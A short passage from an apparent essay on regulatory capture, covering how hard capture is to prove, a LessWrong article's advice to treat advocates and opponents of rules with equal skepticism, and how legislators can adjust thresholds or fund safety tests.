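The word "unjustly" in his definition is useful because it means a careful company can profit from a rule that makes careless ones catch up without this counting as capture. It also makes capture harder to prove, since one must first know how much of the burden each company deserves. Companies may also complain of capture to avoid regulation, so *Reverse regulatory capture*, a LessWrong article, recommends equal skepticism toward those who ask for rules and those who oppose them. It also suggests checking what people said before they had money at stake, which is sensible but of limited use for companies founded to build the product, since they had money at stake from the start.

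Legislators can usually ignore whether a company proposed a rule to hurt its rivals. If the rule would cost a young company 2% of its revenue and do little for safety, they can raise the threshold or pay for the tests themselves.
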